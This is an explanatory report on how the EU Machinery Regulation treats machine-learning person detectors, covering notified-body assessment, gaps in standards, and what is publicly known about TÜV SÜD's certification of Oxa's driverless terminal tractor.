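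For most machinery, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies. The manufacturer must involve a notified body for the six categories listed in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I. According to a European Parliament summary, four of these are mechanical: removable drive shafts, their guards, vehicle lifts, and cartridge-operated tools such as nail guns.

The fifth category is any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The sixth is machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold the systems separately. The notified body has to assess only the learned systems in these machines.

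The manufacturer can choose one of three forms of assessment. The notified body can examine the design of a machine type, after which the manufacturer checks its own production. Alternatively, the notified body can approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or examine every machine individually.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment, or also those that finished learning beforehand. It notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are of the second kind. A camera detector that the manufacturer trains in the factory and then freezes is one example.

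The wording favours the narrow reading, because a frozen network doesn't evolve. The provision on risk assessment also refers to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which seems to mean changes after the sale.

The rest of the Regulation fits the broad reading better. It prohibits machines from changing their own settings where this could create a hazard. A person detector that retrained itself in the field could hardly comply, since any change might make it miss someone. If the two Annex I categories covered only detectors that retrain themselves, they would cover almost nothing that a manufacturer could lawfully sell.

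The criteria for adding a category to Part A also fit frozen networks. A category belongs there if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one of several further conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. A frozen pedestrian detector meets both of these further conditions. The broad reading therefore fits the law as a whole better, although a court could reasonably decide that the wording does not cover frozen networks.

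Companies in the field mostly lean towards the broad reading. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* describes the law's approach as "capability-based" and says that pre-trained models may be covered if they show adaptive behaviour in operation. This doesn't settle the case of a frozen detector, whose output varies from image to image but is always the same for the same image. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits if more products need one.

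CEMA, the European association of farm machinery manufacturers, repeats the law's phrase without clarifying what it means. TÜV SÜD briefly summarizes the new scope in its release on the Regulation, which PresseBox published. The summary refers simply to AI "ensuring safety functions" and doesn't mention self-evolution.

The European Commission is writing a guide that may help with applying the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks the guide's progress, reports that the Commission had released four partial chapters by November 11, 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions and were still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

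The importance of the answer depends on how the manufacturer supplies the detector. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use AI, and has its own rules for them.

| A frozen detector that the manufacturer | If Part A covers frozen networks | If Part A does not cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Builds into its own field robot | A notified body assesses the detection system | The manufacturer declares conformity itself |
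| Sells separately as a device that detects people | A notified body assesses the device | The manufacturer may declare conformity itself only if it follows harmonised standards for such devices that cover every relevant requirement |

Until suitable standards exist, the dispute therefore makes little practical difference for a learned detector sold separately, because the manufacturer needs a notified body under either reading. It matters much more for a company that builds its own detector into its own robot, because under the narrow reading that company could put the robot on the market without any outside check of the network.

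The Commission can amend Annex I. According to the Machinery Expert Group (2025), which advises it, member states had to submit accident data by July 20, 2025, before the new rules applied, and must do so again every five years, starting in 2030. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes. The data will show little about learned detectors unless accident reports record whether a machine was driving itself, and most reports in California did not.

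### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets further requirements for high-risk AI, including rules on data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. In the 2024 version, an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk if machinery law requires an outside assessment. CEMA expected this link before the Act was published and warned its members of additional requirements.

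If the dispute over frozen networks leaves a detector outside Part A, its manufacturer might therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's requirements on training data. Those requirements address one of the weakest points in the evidence for any learned detector.

Most of the 2024 version's requirements for high-risk AI apply to cars and farm tractors only indirectly. The Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under the type-approval laws, so they would affect a driverless tractor only once the Commission wrote such rules for tractors.

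The 2024 version of the EU AI Act would have applied the requirements for AI in products from August 2, 2027. Legislators revised the Act in 2026, so the 2024 version is no longer a reliable source for that date or for how the Act treats machinery.

### What an assessor can use in place of a standard

A light curtain manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards for a presumption of conformity, but the documents available for learned detectors are much less helpful.

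| Document | Use for a learned person detector | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Performance levels for machine controls, without specific requirements for AI | Published |
| ISO 18497 | Design principles and tests for driverless farm machines, without a required detection rate | Published |
| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Advice on including machine learning in a risk assessment | Published, but a technical report without requirements |
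| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions | Draft |
| prEN 50742 | Technical detail on protecting machines against corruption, including cyberattacks | Draft |

None of these gives a manufacturer a presumption that its neural network detects people reliably enough. The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which have a similar legal effect to harmonised standards. It must repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

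ISO/TR 22100-5, *Safety of machinery* (2021), has only about five pages of substance, although its title refers to the implications of machine learning for machinery safety and makes it sound like the closest match. One example is a laser cutter that learns better ways to remove cut parts from a metal sheet and shares what it learns with other machines of the same type. The report treats this continuing learning as harmless because guards keep people away from the cutting table.

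The driverless factory truck mentioned earlier has no such guards. The report instead proposes a detection field that adjusts to the truck's speed, and a speed limit that makes contact harmless. This approach relies on a sensor to make the learned navigation safe. The report's scope excludes safety-related sensors that use AI, so it offers no advice for a truck that depends on one.

Without a suitable standard, a notified body has to judge the machine against the Regulation's general requirements and adapt its existing methods. TÜV SÜD's earlier assessment of a driverless terminal tractor from the Munich company Fernride, done in 2025 under the old Directive, gives some idea of how it does this. TÜV SÜD reviewed the hazard and risk analysis, evaluated the safety concept against ISO 13849, and examined the plan for validating it. For cybersecurity, it used IEC 62443, a series of standards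 for industrial control systems.

TÜV SÜD claimed less for that project than one news report did. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) called the result a significant milestone and reported that the partners had begun moving to driverless operation at a port in Estonia. TÜV SÜD said it had assessed a safety and cybersecurity concept, which paved the way for "further steps towards CE conformity". Approval of the concept is useful, but it doesn't show that the finished vehicle detects people.

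Other certificates for similar vehicles are based on different criteria. Osborne (2025), in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment*, reports that TÜV SÜD used its own "AV Conformity Framework" to certify a system from the American company Outrider. The system has 14 mechanisms for responding to more than 200,000 hazards. The hazard count depends on how finely the engineers divide the hazards, and it doesn't show how often each mechanism works.

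A third company, Embotech, also has a TÜV SÜD certificate. According to EVMagz, it covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity, and the design has redundant perception and two parallel software paths. A buyer couldn't tell from the three companies' certificates which vehicle was least likely to fail to detect a dock worker.

### What is known about the Oxa certificate

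Oxa's vehicle moves trailers in ports, distribution centres and industrial yards. It is the first model to use Oxa NexSys, a package of sensors, computers, driving software and fleet management tools. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD certified the vehicle as autonomous mobile machinery under the new Regulation, after assessing its safety architecture. The assessment included the use of AI in safety functions and protection against corruption. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) says the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity.

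Neither article quotes TÜV SÜD directly, and the company doesn't appear to have published its own statement about the certificate, so it is important to keep track of who makes each claim.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD certified the vehicle under Regulation 2023/1230 | Both articles report it as fact |
| It is the first machinery that TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions | Browning attributes this to TÜV SÜD, and Business Quarter to Oxa |
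| It is "a world-first for Physical AI" | Paul Newman, Oxa's founder and chief executive |
| Oxa has "a certified vehicle ready for commercial deployment" | Newman |

The second and third statements differ in scope. TÜV SÜD can know what it has certified, but other notified bodies also assess machinery, including TÜV Rheinland, according to its *New Machinery Regulation*. Newman's "world-first" is therefore a bigger claim, and neither article contains independent support for it. Oxa's is also not the first driverless terminal tractor with a TÜV SÜD certificate, given the Fernride, Outrider and Embotech projects. The new element appears to be that the certifier treated AI as performing the safety function.

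Newman also said that from January, manufacturers will no longer be able to self-declare a machine whose safety functions depend on machine learning. That is the broad reading of Part A, which Newman presented as settled. If Oxa's network is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, Oxa may not have needed a notified body. In that case, it volunteered for a stricter check than the law required, which would be to its credit. Oxa would also benefit commercially if its competitors had to pass the same check.

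Responsibility for the vehicle is clearer because Oxa will sign the declaration of conformity for the complete vehicle. This makes Oxa responsible for integrating the driving software. Port operators must still assess the risks at their own sites, since identical vehicles create different risks in a busy yard that people cross on foot and in one where they are kept out.

The first certified vehicles are going to Dubai, where a joint venture between Oxa and the Dubai Future Foundation will use them in working ports. EU authorities have no power there to demand logs or investigate accidents. European sales can begin on January 20, 2027.

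### What is not public

The two articles leave out nearly everything an engineer would need to judge the detector:

- the performance level or other target that the safety function had to meet;
- the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, such as speed, darkness, rain and the presence of people on foot;
- the number and design of the tests, and who carried them out;
- how often the detector missed people or stopped for nothing;
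- whether a conventional sensor can stop the vehicle by itself;
- which form of assessment TÜV SÜD used, and what happens when the software changes.

The certificate's significance may depend mostly on what the conventional sensor does. If a safety-rated laser scanner stops the vehicle for any solid object in its path, and the network only helps the vehicle react earlier, the design could be very safe on flat, paved ground, and TÜV SÜD could assess most of it by established methods. But the certificate would then be weak evidence that anyone can assure a learned detector. If the network alone must recognise a person lying beside a container, the certificate would be much more significant, and outsiders would have more reason to ask for the test results.

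Oxa promises on its product page, *Self-driving vehicle technology for industrial autonomy*, that "every decision made by AI can be traced to our design decisions". If this means that Oxa can identify the software version, sensor data and rule behind each stop, such tracing would help investigators and fit the Regulation's recording requirements. But unless Oxa has solved a problem that no one else has, a reviewer can't read a neural network's weights and work out why it failed to detect a person.

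According to Business Quarter, NexSys includes tools for checking new software releases before deployment, and the certificate covers a specified vehicle configuration. Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" can trigger a new assessment, but the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a planned retraining of the network would not count.

If Oxa used type examination, EU rules would still normally require it to tell the notified body about any change that might affect the vehicle's compliance, which would surely include retraining a person detector. But the manufacturer makes the first judgement about which changes to report, and it could miss one that matters. Waymo's school bus problem came from an update to a function that seemed unrelated to school buses.

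Oxa also says that NexSys can be fitted to existing vehicles. Another vehicle may have different brakes, a different camera height or a longer trailer, so the original tests may no longer apply. The certificate for one terminal tractor is some evidence that Oxa's engineers work carefully, but it does not cover every machine fitted with NexSys.

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential, since detailed test results could help competitors and a description of the cybersecurity could help attackers. Neither reason applies to a short summary of the operating conditions, the number of staged encounters with people and the number of misses. If TÜV SÜD had staged 59 encounters without a miss, for example, a reader could calculate that the detection rate in those conditions was probably at least 95%, and buyers could decide whether that was enough for their yard.

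Port vehicles may produce operating evidence faster than farm machines. Oxa advertises a port tractor that can work around the clock, or up to 8,760 hours a year. If the target were PL d, a hundred of these tractors could accumulate the necessary 3 million failure-free hours in about three and a half years, provided their software did not change. A hundred farm tractors working 1,000 hours a year would need thirty years.
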